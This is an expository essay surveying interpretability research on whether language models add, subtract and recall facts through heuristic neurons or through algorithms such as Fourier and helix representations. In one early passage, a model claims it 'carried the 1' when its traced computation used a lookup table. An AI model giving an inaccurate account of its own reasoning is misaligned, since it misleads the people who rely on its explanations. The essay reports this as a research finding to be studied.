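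The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the feature is active where the model has to predict the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a spreadsheet of costs. This is better evidence of reuse than the open-model experiments, because Nikankin and colleagues tested their neurons only on bare arithmetic prompts.

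The model can also use such a result as an intermediate step. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the output "9", but features that recognise the type of expression help direct the result into the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, which don't carry out the column method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that models learn to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but have to develop their own way of doing sums in a single step. The model did look up 6 + 9 in a table of digit sums, but it didn't carry the 1 as it claimed. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence about whether it uses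 an algorithm.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The features also reproduce the model's activity imperfectly. This makes the interventions important, because they changed the output of the model itself.

### How a model recalls a fact

The correct completion of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is "basketball", but nothing about the words "Michael" and "Jordan" implies it. Researchers have found that models still reach such answers through a process that resembles how they do arithmetic.

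Early attention heads first bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the MLP layers respond to the combination by adding various attributes the model has learned about the person, such as the sport, the league and the country. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the layers at "Jordan" can't use the words "plays the sport of" to select the fact that the sentence will require.

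*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this step with a simplified example, in which a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge has a single large weight connecting it to an output that means "in San Francisco". This is the same key-value arrangement, but the key is a landmark instead of a range of numbers. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) separates two operations that one MLP layer can perform at the "Jordan" position. The layer can combine features, for example by recognising the two parts of the name as one person, and it can recall facts associated with the result.

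Lookup in real models is harder to pin down. The Google DeepMind team that studied athletes' sports isolated a part of Pythia-2.8B that could do the lookup for 1,500 athletes, but it needed five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. That is more than 30 neurons per athlete, compared with 14 subtractions per neuron in Llama3-8B. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 50,000 includes every neuron in those layers, and these neurons also help recall many other facts. Still, the team could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer.

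The model must then retrieve the attribute that completes the sentence. Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), blocked attention between selected tokens to see when information reached the end of the prompt. Information from the relation, here "plays the sport of", arrived first, followed by information from the subject.

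Chughtai and colleagues looked more closely at how these two kinds of information produce an answer, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer directly added to the logits at the last position. For the heads, they also worked out how much of this came from the subject and how much from the relation. They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read attributes from the subject. For the Colosseum, these might include "Rome" and "Italy".
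- Relation heads read the request and promote many suitable answers. For "is in the country of", they promote Italy, Spain and other countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both, and add the two results.
- The MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind, without favouring the correct one.

"Italy" gets support from both the subject and the relation, while "Rome" and "Spain" each get support from only one. The correct answer therefore has the highest total, as 158 does in the table of invented scores, even if no single component ranks it first.

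The subject heads show how little coordination this requires. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball" because it responds to the name, even though the sport is irrelevant to the prompt. Other contributions have to outweigh it. The relation heads similarly do not depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the leading relation heads, the model's performance did not fall on average.

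The evidence is strongest for simple prompts in small models. Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small dataset by hand and kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. The role of each layer type also varies between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers play the main part in GPT-style models, while in Qwen models the associations are concentrated more in attention.

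Anthropic's researchers provide the most direct comparison, because they studied facts and sums with the same tools. In a smaller, 18-layer model, they traced the answer "basketball" to two paths, one starting from "plays" and "sport" and the other from "Michael Jordan". Suppressing either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but affected the other path much less. The paths for size and last digit in 36 + 59 can be separated in a similar way.

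### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B do not each have one place in the model, as they presumably would if they were separate entries. They used 2,000 prompts for each model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first measured how much processing the name needs. For each prompt, they found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the vector at the name and still have the model answer "German". The average was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

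The researchers then tested which of these early layers the model could do without. They replaced the activity in some layers with activity from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to recall the fact. By repeating the test, they found minimal paths, sets of layers from which none could be removed without losing the answer. These paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vector as a step. A third of the paths in Llama and almost four-fifths of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

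Hochman and colleagues next let the search continue into later layers and found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use the alternative paths when nobody intervenes, or whether these paths are remnants of training. Each step in a path is a whole layer, so the experiment doesn't identify the neurons or attention heads involved. The main paths still show that recall usually takes several layers. The researchers suggest that this could explain why the layer where a fact seems to be located is often not the best place to edit it.

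Facts, like skills, are spread through the model rather than having one location each, though the two are spread in different senses. Several layers contribute to recalling that Merkel's mother tongue is German, and there may be spare routes to that fact as well, but none of this helps the model recall anyone else's mother tongue. By contrast, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 contributes to at least 100 of the 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100.

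### What sums have that arbitrary facts lack

The two processes share a template, which the table compares for one sum and one fact.

| | "226 − 68 =" | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|
| What the parts detect | Sizes and digits of the numbers | A particular name, and a request for a sport |
| What they promote | A range of numbers, or a last digit | The person's attributes, or sports in general |
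| How the answer emerges | 158 has the highest total | "Basketball" has the highest total |
| What else the parts help with | Thousands of other subtractions | The request helps with any athlete, the name mostly with Jordan alone |

Only the last row separates them clearly, because the tasks differ. Subtractions share properties that help determine their answers. For example, if the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, any non-negative result ends in 8, so a rule learned from some problems works for others. Knowing which sport one athlete plays helps very little in predicting another's.

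The Google DeepMind team describes this difference in terms of microfeatures, which pick out a single example or a few closely related ones, and macrofeatures, which many examples share. "Is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, and "the result ends in 8" is a macrofeature. In a task of pure memorisation, no macrofeature available to the model helps with the answer. The model may still represent some. For example, the team found that Pythia-2.8B represents whether an athlete's first name is George, which is little help in predicting the athlete's sport.

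The team argues that this limits what anyone could discover inside such a model. If one treats each neuron as a lookup table of athletes' names, the network's output is the sum of many tables, and training adjusts the tables until each athlete's correct sport gets the highest total. In a pure memorisation task, a neuron has no description shorter than its table, so the intermediate steps have no meaning beyond the tables.

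Adding up partial contributions does not distinguish a skill from a memorised table, because both can work that way. They differ in whether the contributions can be described more briefly than by listing every case. For example, "results from 150 to 180" summarises a neuron's response to 4,216 subtractions and also predicts its response to a subtraction that nobody has tested.

The same researchers also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of whole numbers, a task with the same kind of input as arithmetic but no rule to learn. They found no meaningful intermediate states in these networks, despite knowing all the training data. If Llama3-8B had merely memorised its sums, its neurons would probably look similarly disordered. Their many recognisable patterns suggest that the model uses the structure of arithmetic. The comparison is informal, because the small networks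 differ from Llama3-8B in many other ways and the researchers published few details of these experiments.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name the model had no information about, and it continued with "Pickleball". This would be expected if the request for a sport contributed its usual votes and the name contributed almost nothing, though the researchers didn't test this explanation with that prompt. Pickleball is a sport, but the answer is a guess. In an unfamiliar subtraction, however, both numbers still match familiar patterns, so the same process can give the right answer.

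Batkin's case also shows that recalling a fact is partly a general ability. The model can recognise a request for a sport and make sports more likely as answers whatever the name, much as a range rule works for any subtraction with a result in the range. Only the link between the person and the sport has to be memorised, and even there the model has shortcuts besides hints in the name. Related facts often occur together, as basketball and the NBA do, and the Google DeepMind team suggests that a model may be able to memorise them more efficiently together than separately.

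The difference between recalling facts and following a procedure becomes clearer as a task grows. If three sports are equally common and an athlete's sport can't be guessed from their name, storing the sports of 1,500 athletes takes at least about 2,400 bits, and doubling the number of athletes doubles the requirement. Extending subtraction from numbers up to 300 to numbers up to 999 adds about 455,000 problems, but column subtraction can solve them without storing anything new. A bag of heuristics falls in between. Its rules for last digits would still apply to the larger numbers, but the model would need new range rules for results above 300.

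## Is the bag of heuristics an algorithm seen in pieces?

Several research groups think range neurons get their information about the size of a result from an orderly calculation, and that heuristic neurons are what such a calculation looks like when examined one neuron at a time. Their case starts with networks far smaller than any language model, in which researchers have worked out nearly the whole method the network uses.

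### Adding numbers like hours on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where only the remainder after division by 113 counts. Clock hours work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers during training and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it can't have relied on a table of the pairs it had seen.

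The network turns numbers into angles. On a clock face, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 300° and 90°, the cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°.

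The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on this clock face its neighbours, 12 and 2, still score 0.87. Using several faces with different spacings, and adding their scores, widens the gap. On a second face with 150° between consecutive hours, 12 and 2 score −0.87, so their totals fall to 0 while the right answer has 2. The closest rivals are now 11 and 3, with totals of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five faces, and its score for candidate *c* is roughly

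Σₖ *s*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which set the spacing, and *s*ₖ is the weight of each face. This method, now known as the Clock, therefore also works by adding up votes.

The evidence that the network uses this method is unusually strong. The researchers replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with short formulas, each based on a single spacing. The network's error rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. When they removed everything but the five spacings from the logits, the error fell by 70%, so the parts their description left out were slightly harming the network's performance.

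The network first memorised its training pairs, then learned the Clock, and only later lost the memorised answers. For part of its training, the same weights therefore held both a lookup table and an algorithm for the same task.

### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can learn a less tidy method. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and in some of them held attention constant, although the Clock needs attention to multiply signals from the two inputs. One such network instead averaged the points for the two numbers, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. The midpoints for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the "pizza slice" that contains the midpoint. This method requires only absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily.

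The Pizza method is less reliable when the midpoint between two numbers lies near the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1, but the method multiplies every score by |cos((α − β)/2)|, where α and β are the two numbers' angles. This factor is 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, it is 0 and the method fails. The Clock has no such factor, so a network's outputs show which method it uses. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, and the Clock formula explained 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer 33% of the time, but three together were right 91% of the time because they fail on different pairs. A network can thus carry out an algorithm by combining several flawed copies of it.

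Even on this simple task, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

### Waves in a language model

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of numbers in a language model, although ordinary addition does not wrap around and so has no obvious need for them. They further trained GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then examined which numbers each layer promoted for "Put together 15 and 93" (answer: 108).

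Some layers promoted all numbers close to 108. Others promoted every even number, or every number ending in 8. The layers' scores for the candidate numbers rise and fall regularly as the numbers increase, and a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves, shows that a few waves account for most of the pattern. Slow waves indicate the approximate size of the answer. Fast waves, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, indicate properties such as its last digit. The researchers call these waves Fourier features.

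The researchers filtered out these waves to test whether the model needs them. Without slow waves in the output of the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 while keeping the last digit right. Without fast waves in the output of the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly has separate paths for size and last digit. The division between attention and MLP layers is less consistent, since Nikankin and colleagues found that MLP layers do most of the computation in Llama3-8B once information about the numbers has reached the "=" sign.

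The waves come from training on ordinary text. GPT-2-small reached 54% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it on addition from scratch, and 100% when they gave it the number vectors of an already trained model and kept these fixed.

Waves in number vectors are still weak evidence of an algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all kinds of language models have them, but that only some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and training method arrange them so that a simple linear classifier can use them. Showing that a model uses an algorithm requires evidence that it calculates with the waves.

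### From two helices to a third

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to show this for the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They studied GPT-J in most detail, which got 80.5% of them right. (Pythia-6.9B got 77%, far above the 30% that Nikankin and colleagues measured, with smaller numbers and an added instruction in the prompt.) They proposed that the model's vector for a number *a* is approximately a fixed matrix *C* multiplied by nine quantities:

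*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)], with one cosine and one sine for each *T* = 2, 5, 10, 100

The first quantity grows steadily, and each cosine-sine pair goes round a circle once every *T* numbers. Combining steady growth with a circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and here four circles share the same first quantity. On the circle for *T* = 10, the number 68 is at the same point as 8 and 18. On the circle for *T* = 100, it is 68 hundredths of the way round.

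The researchers tested this formula with activation patching. They ran the model on one sum, copied the vector for its first number into a different sum in place of that sum's own, and measured how much the logit of the original sum's answer rose. They compared the full vector with its helix approximation and with a standard summary from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. The table shows the highest score at any layer for addition and three other tasks.

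| Task | Full vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

For addition, the helix preserved 86% of the effect of the full vector, compared with 73% for PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it fits anything.

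Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J adds:

1. It represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, use this helix to raise the logits of suitable answers.

This is an ordered sequence, which an unordered bag of heuristics would lack. The individual neurons fit it fairly well. When the researchers fixed all but 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of the same waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and kept about 75% of the performance. The formula has 27 adjustable values, far fewer than the 10,000 inputs it summarises for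 each neuron. The missing quarter may be due to rules that the waves do not capture.

The helix also explains an otherwise odd pattern of errors. Suppose the four circles have equal weight, and each scores a candidate by the cosine of the candidate's angle from the right answer.

| Distance from the right answer | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
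| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

GPT-J comes much closer to choosing an answer that is off by 10 than one that is off by 1. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common in sums that need a carry from the units, as we would expect them to be if the model were forgetting to carry. They suspect that the errors arise in the last step, when the model converts the helix into logits.

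They did not find the operation that turns the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*, and they only conjecture that it uses the trigonometric identities. The first account of the Pizza had a similar gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues tried every input to confirm what the MLP layer produced, but did not explain how the layer produced it. In the table of patching scores, PCA also does better than the helix on multiplication and rounded division. The helix for the answer has a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and the most detailed evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from Llama3-8B, a close relative of Llama3.1-8B. Both accounts might therefore be right, each about a different model.

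### Six months after August

More recent work makes that explanation less likely. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months in a circle and could move six places round it.

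The researchers demonstrated this by patching between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the model's activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an addition, the model tended to answer 14. Even when they copied it from questions about months that the model had got wrong, the patched addition gave the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October, for example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly and made its error afterwards.

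Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total. The neurons form separate clusters for waves of different periods, and the model uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Patching from the question about August also raised the probability of 114. This is expected from the table above, because 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle, so the model needs other information to tell them apart.

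This is good evidence of reuse and of a fixed order of steps, in the model family where the helix had looked weakest, but the account is incomplete. To steer the model towards a different month by changing only the waves, the researchers had to make them ten times stronger than normal. They take this as a sign that the waves alone may not fully control the later layers.

### One group of neurons for each digit

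Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose a structure closer to written arithmetic. They looked for neurons whose activity varies with the calculation at one digit position. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both require 7 + 1 in the units, so a units neuron should respond similarly to both. They found largely distinct groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive each three-digit number as a single token.

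To test the groups, they ran a model on 347 + 231 (= 578) and replaced the units group's activity with its activity on 261 + 512 (= 773). The model then answered 573, which has the last digit of 773 and the other digits of 578. The table shows how often such a swap changed the answer to exactly the intended number, in 200 pairs of problems for each operation.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
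|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama3-70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These results use the selection threshold that worked best for each group, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The swaps failed more often in the larger Llama model, perhaps because the groups leave out more of its mechanism.

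The main difficulty for this account is carrying. Baeumel and colleagues chose problems in which no digit position affected another, which makes it easier for separate groups to appear. In a follow-up test, they replaced the units activity for 347 + 231 with that for 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 requires a carry. If the units group also sent the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572, the answer without the carry, rose much more. They conclude that other components probably handle carries, but they did not find them. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits need a carry, the groups are at most part of an algorithm for addition.

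A circle of period 100 avoids this problem because it represents the last two digits together, so adding 15 to 47 gives 62 without a separate carry. This fits the finding that GPT-J's errors of 10 had little to do with carries.

Baeumel and colleagues assigned an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each Llama3-8B layer they examined to the digit groups, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% of the neurons in each middle and late layer for one operator. The difference may arise because Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varies with a digit calculation, whether or not the answer depends on them. Many neurons may reflect a calculation without contributing much to it.

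Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may partly be fragments of digit circuits. Among the neurons most sensitive to each digit position, they found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. They examined only a small selection by eye, so these examples illustrate the idea more than they test it.

### Shortcuts of increasing length

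Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, conclude the opposite, that models learn shortcuts between symbols and never learn the underlying procedure. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token, and measured accuracy at each position of the answer. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

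Deng and colleagues explain this by how many input digits each output digit requires. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the final 2 depends only on 8 and 9. The 7 before it depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 8 × 9. To measure this dependence, the researchers set all but a few input digits to zero and calculated how often the remaining ones still gave the right output digit. Small sets of input digits predicted the digits at both ends of the answer well and those in the middle poorly, which matches the pattern of the models' accuracy. The researchers infer that models learn the shortest useful rules first and add longer ones only when training requires them.

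They also changed the operation. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between models that learned *a* + *b* + 15 and models that learned *a* + *b*. Reducing the number of possible answers, for instance by keeping only the last digit of the sum, made the task easier. In their view, the difficulty depends on how varied the answers are, not on what the operation means.

This is a plausible description of how the models learn, but weak evidence that they don't use an algorithm. The middle digits of a product combine the most partial results, so an unreliable algorithm would fail there too, and adding a constant to the output is also easy for an algorithm. Deng and colleagues inferred the shortcuts from which digits the models got right and wrong, without examining neurons. Some of the shortcuts are also exact. For example, the product of a number ending in 8 and a number ending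 in 9 always ends in 2, which is one entry in the table that people use for written multiplication. The results do show that these models learned nothing like a reliable procedure for long multiplication, even after tens of thousands of examples.

### Two descriptions of one neuron

The accounts of addition are easier to reconcile. Suppose that a neuron's input follows a wave of period 10 that peaks at results ending in 8. The wave's height is 1 for those results, 0.81 for results ending in 7 or 9, 0.31 for those ending in 6 or 0, and negative for the rest. If the neuron fires only when its input exceeds 0.9, it fires for every result ending in 8 and for no others. It is then both a perfect heuristic and a sample of a wave. Nine more neurons with shifted peaks would cover the other last digits.

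Nikankin and colleagues' labelling procedure would find the same heuristic even without the cutoff at 0.9, because it considers only the prompts on which a neuron is most active. For this wave, those are exactly the prompts with results ending in 8, so the neuron would match the rule perfectly, even though it also responds strongly to 157 and 159. A slow enough wave peaking at 165 would likewise get the label "between 150 and 180". So the labels the procedure gave to 91% of the important neurons are not evidence against a code made of waves.

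McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a general version of this argument in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They trained small networks on modular addition and found that Clock and Pizza networks fit a single description. Each neuron follows a wave with a cutoff, so it responds to a set of related answers that includes the right one. Summing the neurons' outputs picks out the answer that the sets have in common. The Chinese remainder theorem relies on the same principle. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

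Individual neurons in these small networks implement heuristics, and together they carry out an algorithm. Finding heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B therefore does not show that the model lacks an algorithm for addition.

A higher level of description does not turn every bag of heuristics into an algorithm, however. Almost any set of rules that gets most sums right can be described as addition if the description leaves out enough detail. Describing the rules as an algorithm is useful only if it predicts things that a list of the rules does not. It does so for addition, because waves of period 2, 5 and 10 imply rules about even numbers and last digits, but none about remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The unexpected 114 in the experiment with months is another result that the algorithm predicts and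 a list of the rules does not.

Other heuristics fit less well. No wave with one of these periods explains the neuron for multiples of 13, or the one for division results of 1, 2, 7 and 8. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so a neuron that responds only to values from 150 to 180 must use a slower wave or the steadily growing part of the helix. The evidence suggests that heuristic neurons carry out an approximate algorithm for small additions, but a bag of heuristics still describes multiplication and division better.

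### What would separate the two readings

Numbers longer than one token are a separate problem, because the model has to determine the first token of an answer before it has written the rest. *Convergent Evolution* reports that number format affects which method small models learn. When an answer spans several tokens of up to three digits each, every token requires a sum modulo 1,000, and models trained from scratch develop circles. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the outcome depends on the training method. The errors may differ too. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication mistakes, describes earlier work in which errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. That suggests a carry mechanism that the helix for two-digit numbers does not include.

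Researchers could test whether the neurons are separate rules by silencing those already labelled for results ending in 8 and comparing the damage for each last digit. If the neurons are separate rules, results ending in 7 or 9 should suffer no more than results ending in 3. If they are samples of a wave without a sharp cutoff, the damage should be greatest for 8, smaller for 7 and 9, and smallest for 3. Nikankin and colleagues compared only prompts that satisfied a rule with prompts that did not, which would hide any difference among the other digits.

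A more decisive test would be to train a model on additions that never combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 8, but that include many other sums involving each. A model that looks up pairs of final digits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do for 6 and 9, would have no entry for this pair. It should get the approximate size of 226 + 68 right and the last digit wrong. A model that adds angles should answer 294, because it would have learned from the other sums where 6 and 8 lie on the circle.

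## Does the finding hold beyond one-step arithmetic?

Researchers have looked inside models doing other tasks that seem to call for a procedure, including a board game, questions that combine two facts, logic puzzles and short programs. They found something close to a bag of heuristics in some tasks and ordered steps in others.

### Legal moves in Othello

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained only on lists of moves from random games of Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. A move is legal if a straight line from the chosen empty square runs over one or more of the opponent's pieces and ends at one of the player's own. The opponent's pieces on that line then change sides. More than 99% of the moves the model predicts are legal. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025),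 earlier work established that the model first reconstructs the board from the list of moves and then uses it to predict legal moves.

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers examined both stages. Their best guess was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside it. One neuron, for example, fires when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule doesn't take into account who owned B4 and C4 before the move, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the board. It also applies only to those squares, so the same arrangement elsewhere on the board needs another neuron.

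Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They trained decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer, a tree with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The researchers then silenced the neurons that responded to one pattern that makes a given move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move lost more than nine-tenths of its probability in 34% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of comparison positions with a different pattern. As in Llama3-8B, silencing a rule's neurons did more damage where the rule applied, but the damage was far from complete, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

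Heuristics can achieve more here than in arithmetic. The board has only 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, about 16 per square, and any one of them is sufficient. A neuron that detects one of these patterns perfectly can therefore identify a legal move on its own, whereas a rule for results from 150 to 180 must always be combined with other rules to give the answer. A full list of the patterns would be a correct procedure for finding legal moves, but no finite list of range rules covers sums of every length. The task is also easier because several moves are usually legal and the model only has to find one.

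Reconstructing the board is harder because the pieces a move flips depend on the current board, and therefore on every earlier flip. A game can last 60 moves, so a model with eight layers can't replay it one move at a time in a single pass. Applying rules that are usually right and then correcting the errors may be close to the best such a model can do.

### Shuffles that combine

A model can sometimes track a long sequence of events without relying on rough rules. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, to work out the order of three or five objects after up to 100 shuffles. Any two shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, whatever order the objects start in, but Othello moves don't combine this simply. A model can therefore combine neighbouring shuffles, then combine the results, and so on, so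 that seven rounds are enough for 100 shuffles.

Probing and activation patching gave results consistent with this method in some of the models. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then combined shuffles to choose among the rest. These models combine a heuristic with an algorithm, and they generally did worse on long sequences than the first group. Sometimes models of the two kinds differed only in the order of their training data, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether a transformer learns a heuristic.

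### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer and found that the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and, at the same time, uses a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. In the first process, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together these raise the score of "Austin".

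The researchers then tested the intermediate step. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features promoting capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features promoting capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. For some replacements that were not US states, they had to amplify the new features more to change the answer.

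A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the answer "Sacramento". The model must have a second step that takes whichever state it receives and finds the capital. Each step on its own is ordinary fact recall, and the second resembles recalling Michael Jordan's sport, except that the model has supplied the subject itself. Together, the two lookups form a short procedure, because they run in a fixed order and the result of the first becomes the input to the second.

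### When the second lookup is missing

If lookups were fully reusable, a model that had learned two facts could always combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented facts, so they controlled everything the model was exposed to. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on questions that combined pairs of facts from one group. The remaining facts appeared in training only as single facts.

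The model eventually answered every new combination of practised facts correctly. Later in training, it also improved on questions where only the first fact was unpractised. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could recall that fact on its own.

The order of the layers explains this. The model had identified the intermediate item (the equivalent of Texas) by layer 5, so the layers above had to look up the second fact. But when a fact appears only on its own, the lower layers can retrieve it, and the upper layers learn just to pass the answer on. In the Dallas example, the layers that store the capital of Texas have already run by the time the model identifies the state as Texas.

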